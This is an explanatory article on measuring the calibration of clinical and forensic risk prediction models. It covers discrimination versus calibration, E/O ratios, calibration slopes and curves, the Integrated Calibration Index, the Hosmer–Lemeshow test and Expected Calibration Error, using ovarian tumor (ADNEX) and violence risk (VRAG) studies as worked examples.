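# Calibration of predictive models: what it measures and why validation studies rarely report it

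## What calibration means and how it differs from discrimination

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a model or human forecaster gives for an event and the observed frequencies of that event. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain in Denver today. One day cannot show whether that probability was right, because a 30% chance is compatible with both rain and a dry day. But an observer can count how often it rained on all the days when the forecaster gave a 30% chance. The forecasts are calibrated if it rained on about 30% of those days, on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and so on for every probability the forecaster uses.

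As a formula, with Y = 1 if the event happens and Y = 0 if it does not, the condition is

P(Y = 1 | predicted probability = p) = p

for every value p that the model gives out. The vertical bar reads "given that". On the left stands the event rate among all cases with the prediction p, on the right the prediction itself. The manual of CalibrationCurves, a software package on CRAN (the public archive for the statistics language R), has the same equation in slightly different notation. In medicine the cases are patients, the event may be a heart attack or a malignant tumor, and the model computes its probability from predictors such as age and blood values.

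The equation refers only to groups of people. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that nobody can observe an individual's event probability, only whether the event happened. Calibration can still be tested because the test pools many people. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) go further in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* and deny that truly individual risks exist. A patient's predicted risk is the event rate in the subgroup with the same predictor values, and every patient belongs to countless subgroups. A 60-year-old woman who smokes has one risk as a 60-year-old and another as a 60-year-old smoker, and neither is her "true" risk. This is the reference class problem. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician A. P. Dawid (1982) took the similar view that a weather forecast needs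 no "true" probability of rain behind it, and that forecasters would probably disagree about which past days to treat as identical to today.

Models that are equally well calibrated across a group can give the same person very different estimates. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. They varied the modeling technique, the handling of the data, the hospital that supplied the training patients and the random training sample, and applied every model to the same 100 women. With training samples of 10,000 synthetic records that imitated real ones, the middle 95% of the estimates for one woman spanned 0.39 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The span was only 0.04 among models that differed only in their random sample, yet the average calibration of the two sets was similar. The 0.39 figure would not hold in every setting,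 because some of the models were based on data from Rome or Malmö while the test patients came from Leuven, and the ranges would be narrower for a rarer event.

The practice of checking probabilities against frequencies comes from meteorology. Murphy's *The early history of probability forecasts* (1998) reports that some weather forecasts carried odds or probabilities as early as the eighteenth century. The US Weather Bureau made rain probabilities an official nationwide product in 1965, according to Wilks's *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*. Glenn Brier, who worked at the bureau, had already proposed a way to score such forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His score averages the squared differences between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, so forecasters gain nothing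 by overstating their confidence. In his example of ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions, the forecaster scored 0.19, while a flat 30% every time would have scored 0.42 (lower is better; Brier's version gives twice the value of the modern one). Murphy and Winkler's *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) concluded that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities, "reliable" being the meteorologists' word for calibrated. Dawid (1982) defined calibration over a conceptually infinite run of forecasts. For the days with a forecast close to a given value, the proportion with rain is plotted against that value, and the forecaster is well calibrated if the plot follows the diagonal. Brier had already seen that calibration alone does not make forecasts useful, because their usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster moves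 toward 0 or 100%.

### Discrimination and the AUC

Discrimination is how well a model ranks people who have the event above those who do not. A weather forecaster discriminates well by giving higher chances of rain on wet days than on dry ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of people with the event whom the model flags against the share of people without it whom the model also flags, at every possible cutoff. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen person with the event has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Many medical papers call the AUC the c statistic.

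Suppose two women with malignant tumors have predictions of 0.8 and 0.3, and three women with benign tumors have 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The malignant case has the higher prediction in five of the six possible pairs of one malignant and one benign case, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Dividing all five predictions by 100 doesn't change their order or the AUC, but the predictions then add up to 0.018 cancers, when two of the women have cancer.

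*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies the same division to ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumor is malignant. Doctors are commonly advised to offer advanced surgery when the predicted risk is 10% or higher. After the division, no woman's predicted risk could exceed 1%, so none would be offered the operation, but the AUC would not change. The real ADNEX showed a much milder form of the problem when researchers tested it on 894 women. Its AUC was 0.91, which is very good, but there were 23% more malignant tumors than the sum of its predicted probabilities, a discrepancy that the AUC does not measure.

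Predictions can also be calibrated without discriminating between patients. Of the 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumor, a base rate of 49%. If every woman were given a prediction of 49%, the equation would hold at the only value in use, so the predictions would be calibrated. But every pair of patients would be tied, so the AUC would be 0.5 and the predictions wouldn't help a surgeon tell which women were more likely to have cancer. Dawid made the same observation about a forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day.

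Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. Shifting or stretching all the probabilities while keeping their order can restore calibration, and Van Calster, Collins and colleagues used this method to bring ADNEX's predictions closer to the observed frequencies. Such adjustments can't raise the AUC, because it depends only on the order. Raising it requires better predictors or better use of the existing ones.

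### Four levels of calibration

Predictions can match outcomes on average and still be wrong for most individuals. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) therefore distinguish four levels of calibration: mean, weak, moderate and strong. Each level includes the requirements of the levels before it.

Mean calibration, also known as calibration-in-the-large, requires only that the average prediction equal the overall event rate. Giving everyone the base rate satisfies this requirement. A model that Riley and colleagues use as an illustration, which predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, nearly satisfies it too. When they tested the model on 38,642 patients, the number of deaths was 1.01 times the number predicted, but the model overestimated the risk of patients with predictions above 20%.

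Weak calibration also requires that predictions be neither too extreme nor too close to the average. The calibration slope measures this and should be 1. The heart attack model had a slope of 0.72, a sign that its predictions were too extreme, although its AUC was a respectable 0.81. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues call this level weak because it describes the relation between predictions and outcomes with only two numbers, one for overall level and one for spread. A model can therefore be weakly calibrated even if its calibration curve bends above the diagonal in one range and below it in another.

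Moderate calibration means that the equation at the start holds at every predicted value. For example, among patients with a predicted risk of 25%, one in four has the event. This is what most people mean by "calibration". Checking it requires a flexible calibration curve, and therefore more data than checking weak calibration.

Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to equal the event rate for every combination of predictor values. Suppose a model includes smoking as a predictor and predicts a 20% risk for everyone in a group in which half the people smoke. If 30% of the smokers and 10% of the non-smokers have the event, the group's rate is 20%, so the model is moderately calibrated at that value. But the prediction is too low for the smokers and too high for the non-smokers. From a patient's point of view, strong calibration is the most desirable level.

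Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues argue that strong calibration, the strictest level, exists only "in utopia". The model would need exactly the right mathematical form, including the right curve for every continuous predictor and the right interactions between all of them. For a real disease, nobody knows that form, if one exists. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, is free of bias only as the sample size approaches infinity, and even with unbiased coefficients the combined predictions tend to be too extreme for new patients. Predictors are also measured with error, which can differ between hospitals. A model can be strongly calibrated even if it leaves out relevant predictors, because calibration is always relative to the predictors in the model. A strongly calibrated model that does not include smoking can still be wrong for smokers, so even strong calibration does not remove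 the reference class problem.

Testing for strong calibration is hardly more realistic than achieving it. In simulations, four predictors with three categories each produced 81 combinations. With 100 patients, many combinations contained only one person, so their event rate could only be 0 or 1. With 10,000 patients to build the model and another 10,000 to test it, the observed event rates still did not match the predicted risks, even though the model had the correct form. They matched only with 10 million patients to build the model and 10 million to test it. When a predictor is continuous, as blood pressure is, almost every patient has a unique combination of values.

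The authors therefore recommend aiming for moderate calibration. Pursuing strong calibration encourages researchers to build complicated models that fit the noise in their data. They also prove that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model do no worse on average than treating everyone or treating no one, once the harm of false alarms is counted. Their simulation shows that a strongly calibrated model can lead to even better decisions. Researchers can partly check for strong calibration by assessing calibration separately in a few large subgroups, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues did for ADNEX by menopausal status.

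### Development data, internal validation and external validation

A model's calibration depends on the people in whom it is measured. The development data, which the researchers used to build the model, are the least informative place to check it. Logistic regression, the most common method for such models, fits its coefficients so that the average prediction equals the event rate and the calibration slope equals 1 in those data. Mean and weak calibration therefore hold there by construction, however poor the model. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients and deliberately left a strong interaction between two predictors out of the model. Mean and weak calibration were perfect in the development data, and only a flexible calibration curve revealed the error.

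Calibration is typically worse on new data. In the same study, a model with the correct form was built on 100 simulated patients and tested on 10,000 others from the same source. The average prediction was 55% against an event rate of 49%, and the calibration slope fell to 0.80. The cause is overfitting. With few patients, a model picks up chance patterns that do not recur.

Estimates of discrimination show the same optimism. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, repeatedly drew samples from a trial of more than 20,000 trauma patients and fitted a model for death within 28 days, using four real predictors and ten that were noise. In small samples, the AUC in the development data ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 in the full data. In very large samples the optimism almost disappeared, so the objection to using development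 data is much weaker there, at least for the population that supplied the data.

Internal validation estimates how a model would perform on new people from that same population. Collins and colleagues advise against the popular method of randomly splitting the data into one part for building the model and one for testing it, because this leaves too few people for each. They prefer methods that reuse all the data. In cross-validation, researchers divide the data into, for example, ten groups, build the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and rotate until every group has served as the test. In bootstrapping, they draw random samples from the data with replacement, rebuild the model on each, and compare its performance in that sample with its performance in the original data. The average difference is the optimism, which they subtract from the original model's measured performance. For calibration,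 the slope is the informative quantity at this stage. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) note in *Calibration* that the average prediction will match the event rate anyway, because the people come from the same population.

External validation applies the finished model, unchanged, to people from another place, time or setting. ADNEX, for example, was developed on patients recruited between 1999 and 2012 and externally validated on 894 women who entered the study between 2015 and 2019. In external validation, the average prediction often differs from the event rate.

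*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that researchers should test a model in many locations and over time, and that no number of tests justifies calling it "externally valid" once and for all. Collins and colleagues likewise find the label "validated" unhelpful and arguably misleading. It means only that someone did a study, which may have been too small to be precise or may have found poor calibration.

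## Measuring calibration in a validation sample: ratio, slope and curve

To measure calibration, an analyst needs two numbers for each person in the validation sample: the model's predicted probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1. Analysts usually compare the total of the probabilities with the total of the outcomes, then fit a small regression that yields an intercept and a slope, and then draw a curve. These steps check mean, weak and moderate calibration in turn.

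A study of violent offenders in the canton of Zurich illustrates most of these steps. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) is a checklist of twelve weighted items about a person's criminal history, background and mental health. The total score puts the person in one of nine risk bins, each with a published probability of violent reoffending, called its "norm". The norms are the reoffending rates in the development sample, 618 mentally disordered violent offenders in Canada followed for an average of almost seven years. In *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide*, Rossegger, Endrass and colleagues (2014) started with all 465 offenders under the supervision of the canton's justice system in August 2000 and kept the men who had returned to the community and could be followed for seven years. After excluding men who died, were deported or had five or more missing items, they had 206.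 Two psychologists who did not know the outcomes scored the files.

Within seven years, 37 of the 206 men (18%) had a new charge or conviction for a violent or sexual offense. The authors regard the AUC of 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.81) as good discrimination, and it is in line with earlier studies of the tool.

### The E/O ratio

The expected number of events, E, is the sum of all the predicted probabilities. For ten people with a predicted risk of 30% each, E is 3. The observed number, O, is a simple count. The ratio of the two is

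E/O = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₙ)

where p is a person's predicted probability and Y the outcome. A ratio above 1 means that the model overestimates risk on average. Medical papers often print the inverse, O/E, so a reader has to check which way round it is. Hanson (2017), in *Assessing the Calibration of Actuarial Risk Scales*, recommended E/O for offender risk tools, a field that at the time had no convention for reporting the size of a calibration error.

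For the VRAG, everyone in a bin has the same predicted probability, the bin's norm, so E is the sum over all bins of the number of men in the bin times its norm. The paper gives each bin's share of the sample, from which we can calculate the numbers of men and expected reoffenders.

| Bin | VRAG score | Men | Norm | Expected reoffenders | Actual reoffenders | Observed rate | 95% credible interval |
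|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −22 or lower | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | −21 to −15 | 10 | 8% | 0.8 | 1 | 10% | 1–38% |
| 3 | −14 to −8 | 22 | 12% | 2.6 | 0 | 0% | 0–11% |
| 4 | −7 to −1 | 41 | 17% | 7.0 | 4 | 10% | 3–22% |
| 5 | 0 to 6 | 41 | 35% | 14.4 | 6 | 15% | 6–28% |
| 6 | 7 to 13 | 43 | 44% | 18.9 | 8 | 19% | 9–32% |
| 7 | 14 to 20 | 34 | 55% | 18.7 | 11 | 32% | 19–49% |
| 8 | 21 to 27 | 8 | 76% | 6.1 | 4 | 50% | 20–80% |
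| 9 | 28 or higher | 7 | 100% | 7.0 | 3 | 43% | 14–77% |
| All | | 206 | | 75.5 | 37 | 18% | |

The ratio is 75.5/37, or 2.04. In other words, the norms predicted about twice as many violent reoffenders as there were.

An approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio is

(E/O) × exp(±1.96 × √(1/O))

The formula treats E as fixed and O as a count that varies by chance, as counts of rare, independent events do. The width of the interval therefore depends only on the number of events. With 37 events, the factor exp(1.96 × √(1/37)) is 1.38. Dividing and multiplying 2.04 by this factor gives an interval of 1.48 to 2.81, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the overestimation in Zurich.

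When the event is common, the formula gives intervals that are too wide. In the ADNEX study, where almost half of the women had a malignant tumor, the O/E was 1.23, and the formula would give an interval of about 1.12 to 1.35. Van Calster and colleagues instead drew 1,000 bootstrap samples, recomputed the ratio in each, and got an interval of 1.17 to 1.29.

The ratio also depends on what counts as an event and how long the researchers wait for it. Swiss criminal records show a charge only while the investigation is open, so charges that prosecutors later dropped would be missing in Zurich, which may explain some of the gap between E and O. Waiting time mattered in *Long Term Recidivism Rates Among Individuals at High Risk to Sexually Reoffend*, in which Hanson, Lee and Thornton (2022) tested Static-99R, a tool for predicting new sexual offenses, on 190 high-risk men in Canada. E/O was 1.44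 after 5 years, 1.13 after 10 and 1.00 after 20. An analyst who stopped at five years would have concluded that the norms were too high, although expected and observed events matched by year 20.

In a long study, some people die or are lost to follow-up before the end. Hanson and colleagues estimated the 15-year and 20-year numbers of events with survival analysis, which uses each person's data for as long as they are available. With this method, the interval for E/O is (E/O) × exp(±1.96 × SE/O), where SE is the standard error of the estimated number of events. The Zurich team avoided this complication by excluding the men who had died or left, which made the sample smaller and possibly less typical.

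Overestimates for some people can offset underestimates for others in the ratio, but this happened little in Zurich. Expected reoffenders outnumbered actual ones in every occupied bin except bin 2, which had 0.8 expected and 1 actual.

### The calibration intercept and slope

The second step is a regression on the log-odds scale. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a risk of 80% means odds of 4. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds:

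logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

It is 0 at a probability of 50%, negative below that and positive above, and it has no upper or lower limit. The analyst takes the validation sample and fits a logistic regression of the outcome on a single predictor, the logit of the model's own prediction:

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b × logit(p)

If the predictions are right, a is 0 and b is 1, and the equation reduces to P(Y = 1) = p. The coefficient b is the calibration slope. The regression requires only predicted probabilities from the model, so it works as well for a neural network as for a points score, provided no prediction is exactly 0 or 1.

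Suppose the fit gives a = 0 and b = 0.63. For a person with a predicted risk of 90%, the logit is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Multiplying by 0.63 gives 1.38, and converting back to a probability gives 1/(1 + e^(−1.38)), or 80%. By symmetry, a predicted 10% corresponds to an observed 20%. A predicted 50% stays at 50%, and a predicted 1% corresponds to about 5%. When a = 0, a slope below 1 means the predictions are too high for people at high risk and too low for people at low risk, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to 50%.

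The calibration intercept comes from a separate fit, in which the analyst fixes b at 1:

logit P(Y = 1) = a꜀ + logit(p)

Software manuals describe this as entering logit(p) as an "offset", a predictor whose coefficient the program does not estimate. The second regression is needed because the intercept a in the first is the log odds of the event for people with a predicted risk of 50%, since logit(0.5) is 0, and in many samples hardly anyone has a prediction near 50%. If almost everyone's predicted risk is close to 10% in the example with a = 0 and b = 0.63, about 20% of them will have the event. The model then underestimates risk by half, even though a is 0. With b fixed at 1, the intercept is about 0.8, which clearly shows the underestimation.

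The fixed-slope intercept is the amount that must be added to everyone's predicted log-odds to make the predicted risks add up to the observed number of events. It therefore measures the same thing as E/O, which Van Calster and colleagues consider more intuitive. A negative intercept means overestimation and a positive one underestimation, which is easy to misread. Van Calster and colleagues report an intercept of 0.81 (0.62 to 1.01) for ADNEX. Since e^0.81 is 2.25, the odds of a malignant tumor were on average 2.25 times the predicted odds. This shift turns a predicted 10% into 20% and a predicted 50% into 69%, but a predicted 1% only into 2.2%. Predictions near 0 or 100% hardly change when the odds double, which is why the total was off by only 23%. The slope was 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05), so the spread of the predictions was about right even though they were too low on average.

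Van Calster and colleagues cite a model for obstructive coronary artery disease that other researchers tested on 4,888 patients with chest pain in Innsbruck. The calibration slope was 0.63 and the intercept was −1.04, so the predictions were too extreme and too high. They were too high even though 44% of the Innsbruck patients had the disease, compared with 31% in the development data. An analyst can't infer the direction of miscalibration from the two base rates alone, because the predictions also depend on the patients' characteristics. The intercept comes from a fit in which the slope is fixed at 1, so −1.04 and 0.63 don't belong in the same equation.

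Slopes need confidence intervals as much as ratios do. In a synthetic example from the manual of the CalibrationCurves package on CRAN, the same process generated the data for building and testing the model. The slope in the test data was 0.82, with a confidence interval of 0.67 to 0.98. The model was built on 1,000 records with only four predictors, so overfitting should have been slight, and much of the shortfall from 1 was probably chance.

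The VRAG's norm for its top bin is 100%, which has an infinite logit, so the regression cannot use the norms as they stand. Leaving out the seven men in bin 9 gives an intercept of about −1.06 and a slope of about 0.92, which would mean that the VRAG overestimates everyone's risk but spaces the bins about correctly. Keeping them and entering their predicted risk as 99% changes the intercept only to −1.21, but the slope falls to about 0.45, which would mean that the norms are far too extreme. The data clearly show that the norms were too high in Zurich, but the spread of the norms is almost untestable because the slope depends so heavily on seven of the 206 people.

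### Drawing and reading the calibration curve

The intercept and slope describe a straight line on the log-odds scale, so the third step is to draw a calibration curve, which can also show bends. The curve plots the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed proportion of events on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration would follow the diagonal.

The older way to draw the curve is to sort people by predicted risk, divide them into five or ten groups of equal size, and plot one dot per group, with the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the event rate on the vertical. The VRAG already has its own groups, so the norms and observed rates in the table give the coordinates of eight dots, seven of which lie below the diagonal.

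The fewer people a dot represents, the less precisely it estimates the reoffending rate. Rossegger and colleagues calculated a 95% credible interval for each bin, a range that contains the bin's true reoffending rate with 95% probability, given the data and a deliberately vague starting assumption. The norm lay above the interval in five bins (3, 5, 6, 7 and 9). The evidence is strongest in bins 5 to 7, which held 118 of the 206 men. The norms imply 52 reoffenders in those bins, but there were 25. In bin 3, the norm was only one percentage point above the interval.

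The result for bin 9, 43% observed against a norm of 100%, supports only weak conclusions, although it is the most striking. One man who did not reoffend is enough to refute a norm of 100%, and the interval for the true rate runs from 14% to 77%. The norm itself was based on only about nine men, 1.5% of the development sample. The credible intervals do not reflect this uncertainty, because they treat the norms as exact. In bin 8, with eight men, the interval contains the norm of 76% but is so wide that it would also contain a norm of 25%. In the earlier VRAG studies that Rossegger and colleagues tabulate, rates fall both above and below the norms even in bins with more men. In bin 7, for example, the norm was 55% and the reported rates ranged from 29% to 80%.

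When a model gives each person a different probability, the analyst has to create the groups, and the picture changes with the number of groups and the way of cutting them. Grouping also hides differences within a group. If the highest tenth of patients have predictions from 40% to 95%, their dot shows only whether the average is right. A smoothed curve avoids the cuts. It comes from a regression of the outcome on the prediction that can take almost any shape:

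logit P(Y = 1) = s(logit(p))

where s is a smooth function that the data determine. One common choice for s is a restricted cubic spline, a chain of cubic curves that join smoothly and become straight lines at both ends. Another method, loess, works through the predictions one value at a time. To find the height of the curve at 20%, it fits a simple regression to the people with predictions near 20%, with the most weight on the closest, and takes the fitted value at 20%. Then it moves on to the next value. Loess can use the probabilities themselves instead of their logits, which helps with models that predict a risk of exactly 0 for some people.

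Smoothing is also partly arbitrary, because the analyst must choose the width of the neighborhoods or the number of pieces in the spline. Austin and Steyerberg (2014) concluded in *Graphical assessment of internal and external calibration of logistic regression models* that loess curves are adequate for detecting miscalibration, including miscalibration caused by overfitting. The patterns were clearer when samples were larger, events were more frequent and discrimination was better.

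Four shapes cover most of what an analyst sees:

- A curve that stays below the diagonal means that the model overestimates risk throughout, because fewer people had the event than predicted.
- A curve that stays above it means underestimation. The ADNEX curve lies above the diagonal almost everywhere.
- A curve that is above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, and so is flatter than the diagonal, means that the predictions are too extreme, as an overfitted model's usually are.
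- A curve that is below on the left and above on the right means that the predictions are too close to the average. This is less common.

Real curves often combine these shapes, as the one from Innsbruck did.

The curve is an estimate, and without a confidence band a reader can't tell a real bend from noise. In the synthetic example on CRAN, the curve starts at a predicted risk of 0.6%, where the estimated actual risk is 5%, about nine times the prediction. The band at that point runs from 0 to 18%, so the prediction could still be right. Such bands are usually pointwise, meaning that each predicted risk has its own 95% interval. The chance that the whole true curve lies inside the band is lower than 95%.

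A histogram of the predictions along the bottom of the plot shows how many people have each level of predicted risk. Without it, readers give equal weight to every part of the horizontal axis, although 90% of the sample may have predictions below 20%. Austin and Steyerberg (2019), in *The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) and related metrics*, argue that poor calibration in a range with few people should not disqualify a model that is well calibrated for the large majority. That is reasonable unless important decisions depend on predictions in that range, as they do when a tool is meant to identify the few people at very high risk. Many analysts draw separate histograms for people with and without the event, which also gives an impression of discrimination.

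A single calibration curve for several hospitals can average over places where the model behaves quite differently. In *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling*, Barreñada, De Cock Campo and colleagues (2025) used ADNEX results for 2,489 patients from 17 hospitals, merging the smallest to leave 14 centers. Malignancy rates in these centers ranged from 16% to 72%, and average predictions from 10% to 53%. Ordinary methods treat all patients as independent, although patients in the same hospital resemble each other. Barreñada and colleagues recommend fitting a spline curve in each center and combining the curves by meta-analysis. This gives an average curve with a confidence band, which shows how precisely the average is known. It also gives a wider prediction band, which is the relevant one for a hospital considering the model because it shows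 where a new hospital's curve would probably lie.

### The Integrated Calibration Index

It is hard to compare two models by looking at their curves, especially when the curves appear in different papers. The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) reduces a smoothed curve to its average distance from the diagonal. For each person, the analyst reads off the height of the curve at that person's prediction, c(pᵢ), and takes the absolute difference from the prediction. The average over all n people is the index:

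ICI = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − c(pᵢ)|

An ICI of 0.02 means that predictions differ from the smoothed event rates by two percentage points on average. The average is taken over people, so ranges of predicted risk that contain more people count for more. E50 is the median of the same differences, and E90 is their 90th percentile. An older measure, Emax, is the largest distance between the curve and the diagonal, even if few people have predictions there.

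The choice between ICI and Emax can reverse a ranking of models. Austin and Steyerberg built four models of death within 30 days of a heart attack from the records of 9,298 patients and tested them on 6,932 later patients. A random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) was the best calibrated by Emax, with a maximum error of 0.066 against 0.227 for a logistic regression with splines. But the random forest was the worst of the four by ICI, at 0.027, and the logistic regression was the best, at 0.013. The logistic regression had its large error at a predicted risk that hardly any patients had, whereas the random forest was slightly wrong for most patients.

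The confidence intervals are a reason to prefer the ICI to Emax here. They come from resampling both the development and the validation data 2,000 times, and rebuilding and retesting the models each time. For the logistic regression with splines, the Emax interval ran from 0.076 to 0.437, and none of the differences in Emax between the four models was distinguishable from zero. The difference in ICI between the random forest and the logistic regression was 0.014, with an interval of 0.006 to 0.020.

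The ICI's value depends on the smoother used to draw the calibration curve. It also has no sign, so a model that overestimates every risk by three percentage points gets the same value as one that underestimates every risk by three. Random wiggles in the curve add to the average instead of cancelling out, so even a perfectly calibrated model will have an ICI above 0 in a small sample. The ICI is most useful alongside the calibration plot, for comparing models on the same data.

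### The Hosmer–Lemeshow test

Many medical papers report a significance test instead of these measures, or in addition to them. David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow introduced it around 1980 to check whether a logistic regression fits its data. The analyst divides people into G groups by predicted risk, usually ten, and compares the observed with the expected events in each group. Stat-Ease's *Hosmer-Lemeshow Chi-Squared Test*, a page from a software manual, gives the formula in this form:

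HL = Σ (Oⱼ − nⱼp̄ⱼ)² / (nⱼp̄ⱼ(1 − p̄ⱼ))

For group j, Oⱼ is the number of events, nⱼ the number of people and p̄ⱼ their average prediction. Each term is a squared error divided by the variance expected from chance alone. According to *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026), Hosmer and Lemeshow showed by simulation that the sum approximately follows a chi-square distribution with G − 2 degrees of freedom if the model is correct and the groups are large enough. This applies when the model is tested on the data used to fit it. When a finished model is tested on new people, the test usually uses G degrees of freedom. A p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of poor fit.

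In the Zurich data, bin 9 has to be excluded because its norm of 100% makes the denominator zero. Bins 2 to 8 give a sum of 33.3, far above the 5% threshold of 14.1 for seven degrees of freedom, so the test rejects the norms. But squaring removes the direction of the errors, so a tool that underestimates risk could produce the same sum. A parole board could not learn from the sum or its p-value that the norms are about twice as high as they should be.

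The result also depends on the size of the sample. If the Zurich team had followed a tenth as many men with the same rates in every bin, the sum would have been 3.3, far from significant, although the norms would have been just as wrong. In a very large sample, even a small error can lead to rejection. A group of 1,000 people with a predicted risk of 20% and an observed rate of 21% adds 0.6 to the sum. A group of 100,000 with the same error adds 62.5, which is enough by itself to reject the model. As *Risk Models for Breast Cancer and Their Validation* points out, all models are wrong to some degree, so a large enough sample will always lead to rejection, and the test does not directly show where the error lies.

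The p-value of the Hosmer-Lemeshow test also depends on how the predictions are grouped. The sociologist Paul Allison warned that it can change dramatically with the number of groups. In *Alternatives to the Hosmer-Lemeshow Test*, Allison (2014) added that it can differ just as much between software packages using the same number of groups, because the programs assign borderline cases differently. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2022) confirms this by applying the test to two sets of predictions, with every number of groups from 5 to 20 and five ways of forming them, four of which were versions of the standard method of cutting at quantiles. The p-values varied substantially, even among the four standard versions with the same number of groups, so an analyst who wants a particular result can probably find a grouping that gives it.

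Rossegger and colleagues object to a related chi-square test in earlier VRAG studies, which divides each squared error by the expected value. The norm for bin 1 is 0%, so the calculation requires division by zero, and replacing the 0 with a small number makes the result depend heavily on that number. In one study 17% of the men in bin 1 reoffended. With a norm of 1%, this bin alone adds 256 to a sum whose threshold is 15.5. The test should use numbers of men instead of the percentages used here, but it would still be sensitive to tiny expected values. Other VRAG studies used the correlation between expected and observed rates, which is even less suitable because it can remain high when every norm is off by 20 percentage points.

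For these reasons, Van Calster and colleagues call the Hosmer–Lemeshow test outdated and prefer a calibration plot with confidence intervals. Researchers still use the test, and often treat a non-significant result as proof of good calibration. *The prognostic value of DIC score combined with lactate*, a 2026 study of patients with cirrhosis and bleeding, states that a p-value above 0.05 means the hypothesis of good calibration is accepted. But a model can be miscalibrated without the test detecting it, especially when the sample is small.

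*Development of a short-term prognostic model for hepatitis B-related acute-on-chronic liver failure*, also from 2026, cites p-values of 0.68 and 0.52 as support for its model's accuracy in the development and validation patients. It reports a slope of 1.000 and an intercept of 0.000 in both groups. The development patients produce these values automatically, but an exact match to three decimals in independent patients would be a remarkable coincidence. More likely, the researchers refitted the model to the validation patients before measuring its calibration. If so, neither the slope nor the test shows how the original model would perform elsewhere.

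A risk tool's published norms can also be badly calibrated in a sample where a newly fitted model passes the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. Wirove, Olver and Haag (2022), in *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised*, tested the VRAG's successor on people in Alberta whom courts had found not criminally responsible because of a mental disorder. They fitted a new logistic regression of reoffending on the score, and its Hosmer–Lemeshow test was not significant. This showed only that a logistic curve described the Alberta data reasonably well. The published norms implied 101 violent reoffenders within five years among 383 people, but there were 22, giving an E/O ratio of 4.6 (confidence interval 3.04 to 6.95).

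## Expected Calibration Error: how it is computed and where it misleads

Machine-learning researchers usually summarize calibration with the Expected Calibration Error (ECE), the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies over bins of predictions, weighted by bin size. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced the name in 2015. The ECE measures how far the dots of a grouped calibration plot lie from the diagonal on average, as the Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) does for a smoothed curve.

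### The calculation

The calculation has five steps:

1. Divide the scale from 0 to 1 into bins. Fifteen bins of equal width are the most popular choice, according to Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*.
2. Put each person in the bin that contains their prediction.
3. In each bin k, compute the average prediction p̄ₖ and the proportion of people who had the event, ȳₖ.
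4. Take the absolute difference between the two.
5. Multiply it by the bin's share of the sample, nₖ/n, and add up the results.

As a formula,

ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) × |p̄ₖ − ȳₖ|

The VRAG, the violence risk checklist from the Zurich study, already has its own bins, with one norm for each, which leaves only steps 3 to 5:

| Bin | Share of the 206 men | Gap between norm and observed rate | Share × gap | Share × gap² |
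|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.120 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.199 | 0.072 | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.199 | 0.204 | 0.041 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.209 | 0.254 | 0.053 | 0.013 |
| 7 | 0.165 | 0.226 | 0.037 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.039 | 0.260 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| 9 | 0.034 | 0.571 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| Sum | | | 0.189 | 0.047 |

The ECE is 0.19. On average, a man's norm was 19 percentage points away from the reoffending rate in his bin.

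Some researchers square the gaps, average them and take the square root, which gives a root-mean-square gap of √0.047, or 0.22. Roelofs and colleagues prefer this version because it is more sensitive to very bad predictions, which tend to do more harm. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap alone, which is 0.57 for the seven men in bin 9. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests using the maximum for risk-averse applications. But the credible interval for that bin is so wide that the true gap could be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.86.

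The seven people therefore affect each version of the measure differently, contributing 10% of the ECE, 24% of the sum of squares and all of the maximum. Without them, the ECE would be 0.18, the root-mean-square error 0.19 and the maximum 0.26. Rossegger and colleagues derived their "average error of 21.0%" per bin from a sum of squares, so it seems to be a root-mean-square error, which is higher than the plain average.

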